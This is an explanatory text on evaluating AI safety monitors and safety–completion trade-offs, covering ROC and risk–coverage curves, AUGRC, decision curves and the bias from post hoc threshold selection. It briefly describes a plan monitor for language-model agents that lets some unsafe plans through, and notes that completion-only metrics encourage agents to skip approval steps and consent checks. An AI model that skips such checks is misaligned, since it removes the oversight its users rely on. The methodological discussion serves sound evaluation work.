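Two older kinds of threshold plot look much like a trade-off curve but measure different things. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows how well a score separates failures from successes. For each threshold, it plots the share of failures that trigger an alarm (vertical axis) against the share of successes that do (horizontal axis). The monitor that watches for a stationary arm raises an alarm on 87.9% of failures and 7.25% of successes, which puts it close to the ideal top-left corner, even though acting on its alarms gave worse results than ignoring them.

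The ROC curve leaves out when the alarm comes, what the system does next and how common failures are. If failures became twice as common but were just as easy to detect, the curve would stay the same while the number of missed failures doubled. Some failures are also easy to detect for uninteresting reasons. Every failed episode in *RESCUE* ran to the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed time separated failures from successes perfectly. The stationary-arm monitor's area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.979 over whole episodes but fell to 0.637 when the team used only the early part of each task.

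Systems are also hard to compare when they make different mistakes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that each classifier then has its own test set of failures. A method that makes the classifier worse can improve its ROC result by adding mistakes that are easy to spot.

The risk–coverage curve comes from work on classifiers that may decline to answer. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits it to El-Yaniv and a co-author in 2010. Its two quantities, when every error counts equally, are:

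- coverage = inputs acted on / all inputs
- selective risk = wrong actions / inputs acted on

Selective risk is the share of a robot's actions that are wrong, while the unsafe-event rate counts wrong actions as a share of all inputs, including those it doesn't act on. The choice between them can change the impression a result gives. When the robot in the study by Gaus and colleagues acted only on the tenth of its labels it was most confident in, selective risk fell by 46%, but wrong actions per hundred inputs fell by 95%.

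Coverage and completion measure different things. A delivery robot can act on every input and still never reach the customer. It can also defer once, get help from a remote employee, and deliver the meal. Researchers can draw a risk–coverage curve from a single set of labelled inputs without running the system again, so the curve doesn't show how one deferral affects the next decision.

### Seven scores at matched coverage

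A team that has built a new uncertainty score will want to show that it beats the old ones. Gaus and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters compared with the choice of threshold. They used three datasets of human activities:

| Dataset | Activities | Test samples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGO4D | 7 | 1,875 | 63.5% |
| iAssist | 8 | 6,514 | 96.5% |
| GTEA | 20 | 1,954 | about 46% |

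They calculated seven uncertainty scores. Four came directly from the probabilities the classifier assigned to the possible labels: entropy (how evenly the probabilities are spread), the margin between the top two labels, least confidence and variation ratio. Two came from running the classifier 30 times with random parts of it switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. The seventh was the entropy from three separately trained classifiers.

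When the thresholds were matched to let through the same share of EGO4D inputs, the other six scores agreed with entropy on 97.8% to 99.5% of the choices between acting and deferring. Switching from entropy to margin changed the accuracy of the executed actions by less than 0.5%. The first four scores use the same probabilities, so their agreement is unsurprising. The close agreement of the repeated runs and the extra classifiers, which need more computing, is more informative.

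None of the scores was very useful when the classifier was inaccurate. The team trained weaker versions on between 5% and 70% of the training data and checked whether higher uncertainty reliably accompanied errors. It did so only when accuracy was above about 33% on GTEA, 58% on EGO4D and 70% on iAssist, so the EGO4D classifier was only just accurate enough.

The team also removed half the frames from the test recordings and kept the thresholds that had given 80% coverage on clean data. On GTEA, gating did not reduce the error rate. On EGO4D it reportedly cut errors from 38.8% to 11.5%, but the paper does not give the coverage after the frames were removed. Even if every deferral avoided an error, a drop that large means the robot acted on at most about 69% of the inputs. The result is also hard to reconcile with the 19.9% error rate among the most confident tenth of labels on clean data.

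The thresholds failed on unfamiliar activities. When the team held back a fifth of the EGO4D activities from training, the classifier's average confidence was higher on those activities (0.738) than on the familiar ones (0.663), so tightening the threshold would tend to remove familiar activities first.

The same EGO4D labels steered the simulated robot in the narrow passage, where it could go left, straight or right. The team ran three trained versions of the classifier with 20 random scenes each. As autonomy increased, the collision rate rose from 0.072 to 0.352 and the average cost rose from 1.52 to 3.73. When the team compared four of the seven scores at the level where the robot acted alone in about 40% of cases, the collision rates were nearly identical.

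The simulation is too simple to predict how often a real robot would collide. It assigns the seven activities to the three directions arbitrarily, so a wrong label can still produce the right manoeuvre. Each deferral carries a fixed penalty, and the simulation does not model long chains of decisions. When the team replaced waiting with driving straight ahead as the fallback, collisions and penalties rose substantially. The matched comparison of scores covers only one level of autonomy. The evidence that the threshold matters more than the score is therefore strongest for the decisions on the labelled datasets.

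### Simple rules for comparison

A sweep is easier to judge next to rules that don't use a score. Always acting and always deferring are the two extremes of the grid, and deferring at random provides a baseline for measuring how much the score contributes. Suppose robot A, with deferral switched off, completes 90% of its trips and has an unsafe event on 12%. If the company cancelled 46% of the trips at random before they started, A would complete 48.6% and have unsafe events on about 6.5%. A's strict setting has almost the same completion rate, 48.4%, but an unsafe-event rate of 1.0%, so deferring by score clearly avoids more unsafe events than deferring at random.

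On a risk–coverage plot, deferring at random gives a flat line at the overall error rate, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) explains. For comparison, *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) draws the best possible curve by ranking every wrong answer below every correct one in hindsight. With that ranking, a classifier that is wrong 29% of the time would make no errors until coverage passed 71%. For the EGO4D classifier, a score that ranked answers perfectly would give no errors up to 63.5% coverage, whereas the actual score still gave 19.9% errors at 10% coverage.

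Beating random deferral is weak evidence that a monitor works. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared their monitors with random alarms raised at the same rate, and the monitors had lower costs in five of 15 comparisons. But a deliberately reversed version of the stationary-arm monitor also beat random alarms on all four sets of episodes they tried it on. No monitor beat the rule of never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons.

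With OpenVLA-OFT on the harder tasks, stopping every unfinished episode at step 168 required 0.0038 more resets per completed task than never intervening, a difference that could be due to chance. The stationary-arm monitor required 0.0835 more than never intervening. However, in one of the noisier conditions, where 34% of episodes failed, a monitor that reads the model's internal activity required slightly fewer resets per completed task than never intervening.

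### Common plotting errors

Leaving out an extreme threshold can hide the best setting. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost, the chosen threshold produced no alarms on the test data for five of the eight combinations of monitor and intervention. A plot that began at the first threshold with an alarm would have left out those five settings. On risk–coverage plots, the error rate is undefined at the strict extreme because the system never acts. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) therefore starts its curve at one retained prediction instead of zero.

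Tied scores can add points to the plot that no threshold produces. Suppose 40 of 100 decisions share the lowest uncertainty score, and ten of the 40 are wrong. A threshold must let through all 40 or none, so the first real point has 40% coverage and 25% risk. A program that adds the decisions one at a time, and happens to list the correct ones first, will also draw a point with 30% coverage and no errors. The standard formula in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) explicitly assumes no ties. But ties are common when a score is a count, as with the stationary-arm monitor, whose score can take fewer than 30 values in an episode.

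Pooling results can also distort a curve. The study of Pap smears trained its classifier five times and adjusted the confidence scale separately each time. A score of 0.9 could therefore mean something different in each version of the classifier, and the pooled curve can differ noticeably from the average of the five separate curves.

Shortening an axis can change which system appears better. If the completion axis for the two delivery robots starts at 70%, the points for both strict settings disappear. Readers then see that A beats B on both measures at the middle setting, but not that B completes more deliveries at the strict setting, where both robots have the same unsafe-event rate.

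The lines between plotted points show results that nobody measured. A straight line from A's middle setting to its strict one passes through 62.3% completion and a 2.0% unsafe-event rate. The company could get those averages by picking one of the two settings at random before each trip, but a threshold halfway between them might do better or worse. In the *AutoAgent0* sweep, two neighbouring settings gave quite different collision counts, perhaps by chance.

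It is also unfair to compare a full sweep of one system with a single point for its rival. A's maker could plot all three of A's settings and only the middle setting of B, which A beats on both measures. B's maker could do the same with A's strict setting. A rival with an adjustable threshold needs a sweep too. A single point is fair only when the rival has no adjustable threshold, and the caption should make this clear.

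### When the threshold changes nothing

A threshold sweep sometimes produces a flat curve. *NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) is a monitor that checks a language-model agent's plan before the agent runs any tools. It looks for violations using nine fixed rules and a scan of the plan's details, and a learned model adds a risk score between 0 and 1. NEXUS then allows the plan, blocks it, asks the user to confirm it or sends it back for revision.

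The score has two thresholds. One decides between blocking and asking the user when a plan has exactly one critical violation. The other sends a plan with no violations to the user if its score is high enough. At every setting in the grid, NEXUS caught 94.2% of the unsafe plans and interrupted one of the 25 safe plans (4.0%). The rules alone gave the same two figures. Changing the thresholds affected only how often NEXUS chose the right one of the four responses.

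The blocking threshold could not have changed the catch rate, because a plan counts as caught whether NEXUS blocks it or asks the user. Hossain and colleagues attribute the rest of the flat result to the rules and the scan, which they say flag every unsafe plan. They conclude that operators can adjust the thresholds without compromising safety. But in their own results, NEXUS allowed six of the 103 unsafe plans.

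The flat line also can't continue to the end of the range. With the second threshold at zero, NEXUS would never allow a plan without asking, so it would catch every unsafe plan and interrupt every safe one. The lowest value the paper lists is 0.10. Somewhere below that, NEXUS would start to catch the six missed plans, with an unknown number of extra interruptions. Even then, the catch rate would not measure prevented harm, because Hossain and colleagues scored written plans without running them, and a hurried user might approve a dangerous plan when NEXUS asks.

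## Why no single number settles the comparison

If the officials use a single score to decide which robot to license, the result depends on which score they choose. With each robot at its best setting, B has the higher safe-completion rate, 86% against 82%. If the city tolerates unsafe events on at most 3% of trips, A completes more deliveries, 76.2% against 56.6%. If the limit is 1%, B completes more, 56.6% against 48.4%.

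The argument that no score can get around this has three premises:

1. The result has at least two dimensions, harm and completed work, and neither rate determines the other.
2. Trade-off curves can cross, so that one system completes more tasks under a strict safety limit and the other completes more under a loose one.
3. Users differ in how much completed work they would give up to avoid one unsafe event.

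When two systems' safety-completion curves cross, system A is better for some users and system B for others. A single score can only rank A higher, B higher or the two equal, so the ranking will be wrong for some users.

The third premise is the easiest to dispute. Governments already put official values on injuries when they decide which roads to improve, and a city could use the same values for robots. But those values would cover only injuries, not missed deliveries. A missed delivery usually matters more to somebody waiting for medicine than to somebody waiting for lunch, so a pharmacy and a sandwich shop could accept the same value for an injury and still want different robots.

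### The same trips at three prices

A simple way to combine the two rates is to subtract a penalty for harm:

score = completion rate − *c* × unsafe-event rate

Here *c* is the number of completed deliveries that one unsafe trip cancels out. With *c* = 5, A's middle setting scores 76.2 − 5 × 3.0 = 61.2. The scores for all six settings are:

| *c* | A, permissive | A, middle | A, strict | B, permissive | B, middle | B, strict |
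|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 73.2 | 47.4 | 84.0 | 69.2 | 55.6 |
| 5 | 48.0 | 61.2 | 43.4 | 44.0 | 53.2 | 51.6 |
| 20 | −72.0 | 16.2 | 28.4 | −106.0 | −6.8 | 36.6 |

If each robot runs at its best-scoring setting for each value of *c*, B scores higher at *c* = 1 (84.0 to 80.0), A at *c* = 5 (61.2 to 53.2) and B at *c* = 20 (36.6 to 28.4). B therefore suits a city that gives either very little or a great deal of weight to unsafe events, while A suits a city in between. Designers of air-traffic alerts face the same problem when they add up weighted penalties for collisions and needless alerts.

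### When one system is better throughout

A single number can settle the comparison if one system's curve dominates the other's along its whole length. For every setting of the weaker system, the stronger one then has a setting that is at least as good on both completion and unsafe-event rate, and better on one. Any score that rises with completion and falls with the unsafe-event rate therefore ranks the stronger system higher, because that system has a setting that beats the weaker system's best. Completion under a fixed safety limit can produce a tie but can't reverse the order.

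If the two robots had only their middle settings, A would win at every value of *c* above zero, because it completes more deliveries than B with fewer unsafe events. This *dominance* also motivates area scores. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) notes that a classifier whose ROC curve lies strictly above another's performs better at every threshold, which suggests using the area under the curve as a summary. When the curves cross, a larger area no longer means better performance at every threshold.

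A robot can have a lower completion rate and a higher unsafe-event rate than another robot, yet a higher safe-completion rate, because safe completion also depends on how many of the unsafe events happen on finished trips. Suppose one robot finishes 90% of its trips and has unsafe events on 8%, all of them finished trips. Its safe-completion rate, the share of trips finished without an unsafe event, is 82%. A second robot finishes 88% of its trips and has unsafe events on 9%, all of them unfinished trips, so its safe-completion rate is 88%.

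### Accuracy and F1

Researchers often evaluate the monitor inside a system separately, by its accuracy, which is the share of situations it correctly labels as dangerous or harmless. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, where more than half of the papers on two-way classifiers used it. But accuracy reflects the harm from errors only if a false alarm is as harmful as a missed danger.

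Accuracy alone is seldom a good way to compare safety monitors for a robot among pedestrians. If danger arises on ten of 1,000 trips, a monitor that never raises an alarm misses all ten dangers but is 99% accurate, while one that catches all ten and raises 20 false alarms is 98% accurate.

The F1 score, a common alternative, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of dangers caught:

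F1 = 2 × dangers caught / (2 × dangers caught + false alarms + missed dangers)

The F1 formula leaves out the harmless trips that the monitor correctly left alone. A monitor that catches eight dangers, misses two and raises 20 false alarms has an F1 of 0.42, whether it watched 100 trips or 100,000.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) judged 32 measures by two criteria. A measure should not, on average, give wrong probabilities a better score than correct ones. It should also measure either statistical performance or the value of the resulting decisions, properly accounting for the harm from errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both criteria.

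One example is a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. At a threshold of 10%, it flagged 414 of 434 malignant tumours and 164 of 460 benign ones, for an F1 of 0.82. The same predictions give an F1 of 0.76 if the benign tumours are the ones to detect. Correcting the model's probabilities to fit the new patients better lowered both accuracy and F1.

### Safe completion

Safe completion is a better headline figure than plain completion because it doesn't reward agents for skipping approval steps and consent checks. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) warns that measuring completion alone encourages this.

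Because safe completion scores every outcome other than a safe delivery as zero, it gives little weight to harm. An unsafe event lowers the score by one delivery if the trip would otherwise have been a safe delivery, and has no effect if the trip fails anyway. At their permissive settings, robot B makes 40 more safe deliveries than robot A per 1,000 trips but has 20 more unsafe trips. Safe completion favours B and doesn't show the extra unsafe trips. A company that tuned either robot to maximise safe completion would choose the permissive setting.

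Publishing two more rates fixes this. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), which tests a method for making web-browsing agents follow policies, defines separate measures for completion, policy compliance and the two combined. From those three, readers can work out all four cells. For example, the share of episodes that were unfinished and unsafe is 1 − completion − compliance + safe completion. This works only if all three figures come from the same runs and use the same definition of a violation. In one of the two benchmarks in *HarmonyGuard*, a language model judges compliance while fixed rules determine the other measures, so the cells could be inconsistent.

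### The area under the ROC curve

The area under a monitor's ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting it as a measure of how well a model separates the two groups. Because the area isn't meant to reflect costs, they reject the common complaint that it misleads when failures are rare, and they say that no value is high enough to show that a model is useful.

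The area depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a software update divides all of the delivery robot's risk estimates by ten. The area stays the same, but the estimate at the burst water main drops from 0.35 to 0.035. The robot drives on because the estimate is now below the limit, which is still 0.20.

Small differences in area can also matter little. Gaus and colleagues compared seven uncertainty scores on first-person video. The area ranged from 0.647 to 0.673, but the scores led to nearly the same choices between acting and deferring.

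The statistician David Hand makes a deeper criticism. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the area is equivalent to an average loss over many possible cost ratios, as Flores and colleagues explain. The distribution of the model's own scores determines how much each ratio counts. The area would therefore weigh a missed danger differently for two robots with different software, and no user would have chosen either weighting. Flores and colleagues consider the area appropriate when a limited number of places, such as intensive-care beds, go to the highest-ranked cases and the number of places varies, but a robot that decides separately at each obstacle isn't allocating limited places.

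An evaluator could instead compare the areas under the trade-off curves, but the winner then depends on the range of unsafe-event rates included. With straight lines between the settings, A averages 76.4% completion and B 73.6% over unsafe-event rates from 1% to 8%. Between 1% and 2%, however, B leads with an average of about 59%, compared with about 55% for A.

### The area under the risk–coverage curve

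The most common single score for classifiers that may decline to answer is the area under the risk–coverage curve. It averages selective risk (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) shows that a few confident mistakes can dominate this average.

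Mistakes in confident answers add more to the area under the risk-coverage curve because selective risk divides errors by the number of answers accepted. If the classifier's most confident answer is wrong and the next ones are right, selective risk starts at 100%, then falls to 50% and 33% as the threshold lets more answers through. With 20 answers, a mistake in the most confident one adds 0.180 to the area, 72 times the 0.0025 added by a mistake in the least confident one.

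*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* gives the general weight of a mistake as −ln(1 − *G*), where *G* is the share of inputs with equal or lower confidence. The weight is 0.69 for a mistake at median confidence and 4.6 for one at the 99th percentile.

The area under the risk-coverage curve can rank the worse system first. Traub and colleagues compared two methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. DG-Res had the more accurate classifier, and its confidence score was better at ranking wrong answers below correct ones, yet MCD-PE had the better area. Most of the penalty to DG-Res came from a few confident mistakes out of 446. The photographs behind the most confident mistakes were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so errors in the dataset probably contributed to the result.

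The extra weight that this area gives confident mistakes comes from dividing by a small number of accepted answers, and is unrelated to how much harm a mistake does. A safety engineer might still want confident mistakes to count for more, because a threshold will seldom stop them.

Traub and colleagues propose dividing by all inputs instead:

generalised risk = wrong answers acted on / all inputs

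This is the same kind of denominator as in the unsafe-event rate. They call the area under the new curve AUGRC, for area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. In the example with 20 answers, the most confident mistake now adds 0.05 and the least confident one still adds 0.0025. The ratio of 20 reflects the number of settings that let each mistake through. When every error counts equally, the area depends on only two quantities:

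AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

AUROC here is the area under the ROC curve for telling wrong answers from correct ones. Raising either AUROC or accuracy while the other stays fixed always improves the AUGRC. For Gaus and colleagues' video classifier, with an accuracy of 0.635 and an AUROC of 0.666, the formula gives 0.144, which means the robot would act on a wrong label for 14.4% of inputs, averaged over all levels of coverage. A random score would give 18.3% and a perfect ranking 6.7%, so the actual score gives about a third of the possible improvement over random.

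Changing the measure affects published rankings. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores, and the top three changed on five of the six datasets. On CIFAR-10, DG-Res rose from eighth to third and MCD-PE fell from fifth to seventh.

AUGRC still averages over settings that a given user would never choose. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) point out in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that the older measure, AURC, is the expected performance when someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random. AUGRC uses the same average, though nobody would choose a robot's threshold at random.

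Two very different classifiers can also have the same AUGRC. It is 0.100 both for a classifier that is 80% accurate with a useless confidence score and for one that is 70% accurate with an AUROC of 0.738. A user who always acts should take the first, which makes 20 errors per hundred inputs instead of 30. Since the averages are equal, the second must make fewer errors somewhere at lower coverage, and a cautious user may prefer it.

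Traub and colleagues intend AUGRC mainly for researchers who develop general methods and don't know how others will use them. For applications where some levels of risk or coverage are irrelevant, they suggest using the area under only part of the curve. That would remove the irrelevant settings, but it still wouldn't measure completed tasks or the burden of a deferral.

### Prices and limits

A weighted penalty makes the user's preferences explicit. Gaus and colleagues assign one penalty to each wrong action and another to each deferral, then choose the threshold with the lowest expected total. When the penalty for a wrong action was 20 times that for a deferral, the best threshold was 0.236. At low ratios it was 1.0, which means the robot should always act. The user has to supply the penalties, and the formula assumes that every deferral is equally bad and that the fallback never fails.

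Users may find it hard to set a penalty for declining to answer. Franc and colleagues note that the harm of an error and the harm of declining can have different physical units, as with an injury and a late meal. Users can avoid setting a penalty by choosing a maximum risk and maximising coverage, or by choosing a minimum coverage and minimising risk. Franc and colleagues prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which is to act when the expected loss is below a cut-off. The proof covers separate decisions, but not a trip on which one stop changes what happens next.

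A fixed safety limit is also easier to explain to the public than a number of deliveries worth giving up to avoid one unsafe trip. It makes particular sense when the harm falls on people who gain nothing from the robot, such as pedestrians. But a limit still implies such a number, which can differ between systems. Under a 1% limit, both robots must move from their middle setting to their strict one. A then loses about 14 deliveries for each unsafe trip avoided, while B loses only between five and six. Van Calster and colleagues make a related objection to rules such as "find at least 90% of cancers", which can require very different thresholds depending on how common the disease is and how many false alarms the model raises.

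A fixed safety limit can also let a single trip decide the comparison. A's middle setting had exactly 30 unsafe trips in 1,000, so it just meets the 3% limit. With one more unsafe trip, A would have to use its strict setting, its completion rate would fall from 76.2% to 48.4%, and B would win.

### A decision still needs one ordering

If a city will license only one robot, its officials need a ranking, and a curve of safety against task completion doesn't help them much on its own. That ranking only has to suit their city, so their need for one doesn't justify a single score for every buyer. Evaluators can help by showing how the top-ranked robot changes as officials give safety more or less weight relative to task completion.

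Medicine has a well-developed method for this, called decision curve analysis. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes net benefit, the measure it uses, as a profit calculated with an exchange rate. In cancer diagnosis, the income is the number of cancers found, the expenditure is the number of unnecessary biopsies, and the exchange rate is how many unnecessary biopsies one found cancer is worth.

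In their invented example, 10% of the men who might have a biopsy have high-grade prostate cancer. A further test would correctly flag 40% of the men with the cancer and wrongly flag 10% of the others. Among 1,000 men, that is 40 cancers found and 90 unnecessary biopsies. A doctor who would accept nine unnecessary biopsies to find one cancer gets these results:

- biopsy the men with a positive test: 40 − 90/9 = 30
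- biopsy everyone: 100 − 900/9 = 0

The test is clearly worthwhile for this doctor. But for a doctor who would accept 19 unnecessary biopsies, biopsying everyone is better, with a net benefit of about 53 compared with about 35 for the test. A decision curve plots the net benefit of the test over a range of such preferences, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one.

The score for the delivery robots works the same way, with completed deliveries as the currency and *c* as the exchange rate. B's permissive setting and A's middle setting tie when 94.0 − 10*c* = 76.2 − 3*c*, which gives *c* ≈ 2.5. A's middle setting and B's strict setting tie when 76.2 − 3*c* = 56.6 − *c*, which gives *c* = 9.8. If licensing neither robot counts as zero, the full ordering is:

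| Completed deliveries that one unsafe trip cancels out | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 2.5 | B, permissive |
| 2.5 to 9.8 | A, middle |
| 9.8 to 56.6 | B, strict |
| More than 56.6 | Neither |

The officials don't have to agree on exactly how many deliveries they would give up to avoid one unsafe trip. If one says four and another says eight, both should choose A. If they say five and fifteen, they disagree about how bad an unsafe trip is, and more test data may not settle that.

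A safety limit can also have a range. Robot B completes more deliveries than robot A under any limit from 1% to just below 3%. Robot A completes more from 3% to just below 10%, and robot B completes more again from 10% upwards. Neither robot has a tested setting that meets a limit below 1%.

Vickers and colleagues insist on choosing the range of reasonable thresholds before checking which option is best. If one option is best across the whole range, users can adopt it without stating their exact preferences. The tumour model came close to this. Clinicians from several countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% reasonable, which means accepting 19 unnecessary operations per cancer at the low end and 1.5 at the high end. Across that range, the model had a higher net benefit than giving advanced surgery to all patients or to none. If the best option changes within the range, as it does for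 the robots between *c* = 1 and *c* = 20, Vickers and colleagues would call the benefit unproven or limit the recommendation to users with particular preferences.

Plotting thresholds outside the agreed range does no harm if readers can tell which part matters. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* plots thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 but bases its interpretation on 0.05 to 0.30, a range fixed in advance. A missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral at a threshold of 0.05, and about 2.3 times as much at 0.30.

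If users must have a single number, they can average over the agreed range of thresholds only. Flores and colleagues tried this with four models that predict breast cancer risk. Guidelines disagree about how high the risk should be before a doctor recommends the preventive drug tamoxifen, with thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. One model, which the team had adapted to a threshold of 2%, had the worst log loss, a standard error score that covers all possible thresholds. It scored 0.193, compared with 0.155 or 0.156 for the others. But its average loss between 1.66% and 3% was the lowest, at 0.0123 compared with 0.0153 for the others.

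That ranking held when the team moved the ends of the range moderately. The method requires scores that work as probabilities. It also gives equal weight to preferences across the chosen range, which is a judgement, but one that users can see and dispute.

### Why a primary measure is still needed

Publishing every measure gives each company more results to choose from. A's maker can truthfully advertise the most deliveries under a 3% limit, and B's maker can truthfully advertise the highest safe-completion rate or the most deliveries under a 1% limit. Counting wins doesn't settle the comparison either, because the count depends on which comparisons are included. The six above consist of one for safe completion, two for the limits and three for the prices. B wins four and A wins two, but adding a 2% limit and *c* = 30 would give B two more wins without any new trips.

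With dozens of measures available, someone who searches long enough will probably find one that makes their system look good. Van Calster and colleagues call this "performance hacking". They recommend using a small core set of measures and plots and publishing more protocols in advance. An evaluation of the robots likewise needs one primary measure, named before the test, such as completion under a 3% limit. It should also include the full sweep and the other measures, so that a city with a stricter limit can see that it should choose B.

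## How choices made after the results bias them

Suppose A's maker names completion under a 3% limit as its primary measure only after seeing all its test results. The officials can't tell this from the report, but it makes the figure weaker evidence. The maker picked the measure because A did well on it, and A may have done well partly by luck.

Post hoc tuning means choosing a threshold, metric or subset after seeing the results that will be reported for it. An engineer who reports the lowest unsafe-event rate in the sweep introduces the same bias whether they are honestly looking for the safest setting or trying to mislead.

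### Four kinds of choice

Developers normally choose a threshold by trying many of them on calibration data. They should use the test data only to report results after their choices are fixed. If they also use it to choose the threshold, the winning rate can overstate what a customer should expect. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved a starting program by tuning it on one year of data, but the gains were two thirds smaller on a later year. Some of that drop may come from real differences between the years.

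The choice of metric offers similar freedom. *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (Ghosal, 2025) describes four definitions of the "optimal" cut-off for a medical test and notes that they can select different values. The most widely used is the Youden index, which is sensitivity (the share of ill people the test flags) plus specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) minus one. Another definition takes the point on the ROC plot closest to the corner where sensitivity and specificity are both 100%. Suppose a robot's alarm catches 99% of dangers and stays silent in 65% of harmless situations at one setting, while at another the figures are 80% and 82%. The first setting has the higher Youden index (0.64 against 0.62), but the second is closer to the corner (a distance of 0.27 against 0.35).

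Either definition is defensible if somebody picks it for a reason such as the harm a missed danger could do, but not if they pick it because it favours a particular product. If a maker compares its robot with an equally good one on five unrelated measures, its robot has a 97% chance, or 1 − (1/2)⁵, of leading on at least one. Real measures overlap, so the chance is somewhat lower. Looking at many measures is still a good way to find out why a robot fails, as long as the maker presents any pattern as something to test next.

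Showing only some of the routes or thresholds can also be reasonable. For example, a city without trams can ignore the routes that cross tram lines. But *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a widely used collection of datasets, quotes papers that report results on 22 datasets from the archive, or on 48 of 85, without explaining the selection. It objects that readers can't rule out cherry-picking, and that a well-chosen subset can make an idea with no merit look good, though it doesn't accuse anyone of doing this.

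*A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) points out that significance tests no longer control the rate of false discoveries when the reporter selects the results. If there is no real difference between two robots, comparing them separately on ten groups of routes, each at the usual 5% level, has a 40% chance of producing a "significant" difference in at least one group.

Finally, a developer can rerun the evaluation until the result looks good. This is easy with language-model agents because the same agent often behaves differently on the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run of an expense-claim task and 0.10 on another, although the software started from the same state each time. On its best run, the Qwen model tied with an Opus model.

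Averaging over many tasks reduces the variation but does not remove it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at a standard set of software tasks. The score from a single run of the whole set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the model's sampling randomness set to zero. At 1.5 points, the best of ten runs would average 2.3 points above the agent's true score. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that published improvements of two or three points may be noise.

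Repeating a run is fine when the simulator has crashed, or when the developer wants to measure the variation and reports every run. The same applies to repeating training. *Position* (2026), a paper on making research easier to verify, lists picking the best version from several training attempts as a bad practice and a possible reason nobody can reproduce some results.

### The lowest of ten rates

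All four practices bias results through the same statistical effect. Each observed rate differs from the true rate by chance, so picking the best of several observed rates partly selects for good luck.

The following example is invented. A company tests ten settings of a delivery robot, with a separate batch of 200 episodes for each. The threshold happens to make no difference to safety in this range, so the true unsafe-event rate is 4% at every setting. Each batch should then have about eight unsafe episodes, give or take three. A single setting has only a 9.5% chance of showing four or fewer, which is a rate of 2% or lower. But the chance that at least one of the ten does so is:

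1 − (1 − 0.095)¹⁰ ≈ 63%

On average, the lowest of the ten rates is 2.0%. If the company reports that rate, the robot looks twice as safe as it is, because another 200 episodes at the same setting would average 4%.

The bias grows with the number of settings:

| Settings tested, 200 episodes each | Average of the lowest observed rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 3.2% |
| 10 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

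A fixed safety limit makes this worse, because the company needs only one setting that passes. None of the ten settings meets a 3% limit, but any one of them would appear to meet it 31% of the time, and at least one of the ten would appear to meet it more than 97% of the time.

More episodes help. For ten independent settings with the same true rate *p* and *n* episodes each, the lowest observed rate is on average roughly:

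*p* − 1.54 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 2,000 episodes per setting instead of 200, the lowest observed rate averages about 3.3%. The bias is also smaller when the settings' true rates differ widely. If one setting has a true rate of 1% and the other nine have 8%, the safest setting will nearly always have the lowest observed rate, and that rate will need little correction. The bias is largest when the settings are nearly equal and the batches are small, which is also when the choice between them matters least for safety.

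### Settings that share the same episodes

A well-run sweep reduces this bias by giving every setting the same tasks and random seeds. Suppose one of the shared trips passes a street festival where the robot hits somebody at every setting. The results for all ten settings then include that accident, so the company can't avoid reporting it by choosing a different setting. If each setting had been tested on a separate batch of trips, some would have missed the festival by luck, and one of those would probably have been chosen.

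If the results of any two settings have a correlation of ρ, the average gap between the true rate and the lowest observed rate is about √(1 − ρ) times as large as it would be if the results were independent. With a correlation of 0.8, the lowest of the ten rates would average about 3% instead of 2%. If all ten settings had unsafe events on the same trips, their rates would be identical and choosing between them would add no bias.

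Sharing episodes doesn't make any single rate more precise. If the shared batch happens to contain no festival, all ten rates will be too low. That error averages out over many sweeps, but a company usually runs only one.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports a similar effect for image classifiers. It shows, in theory and in experiments, that a test set stays useful for longer when the models compared on it make similar predictions. The protection is limited, because two models that agree on 85% of the images can still differ in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

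### Choosing the cut-off of a depression questionnaire

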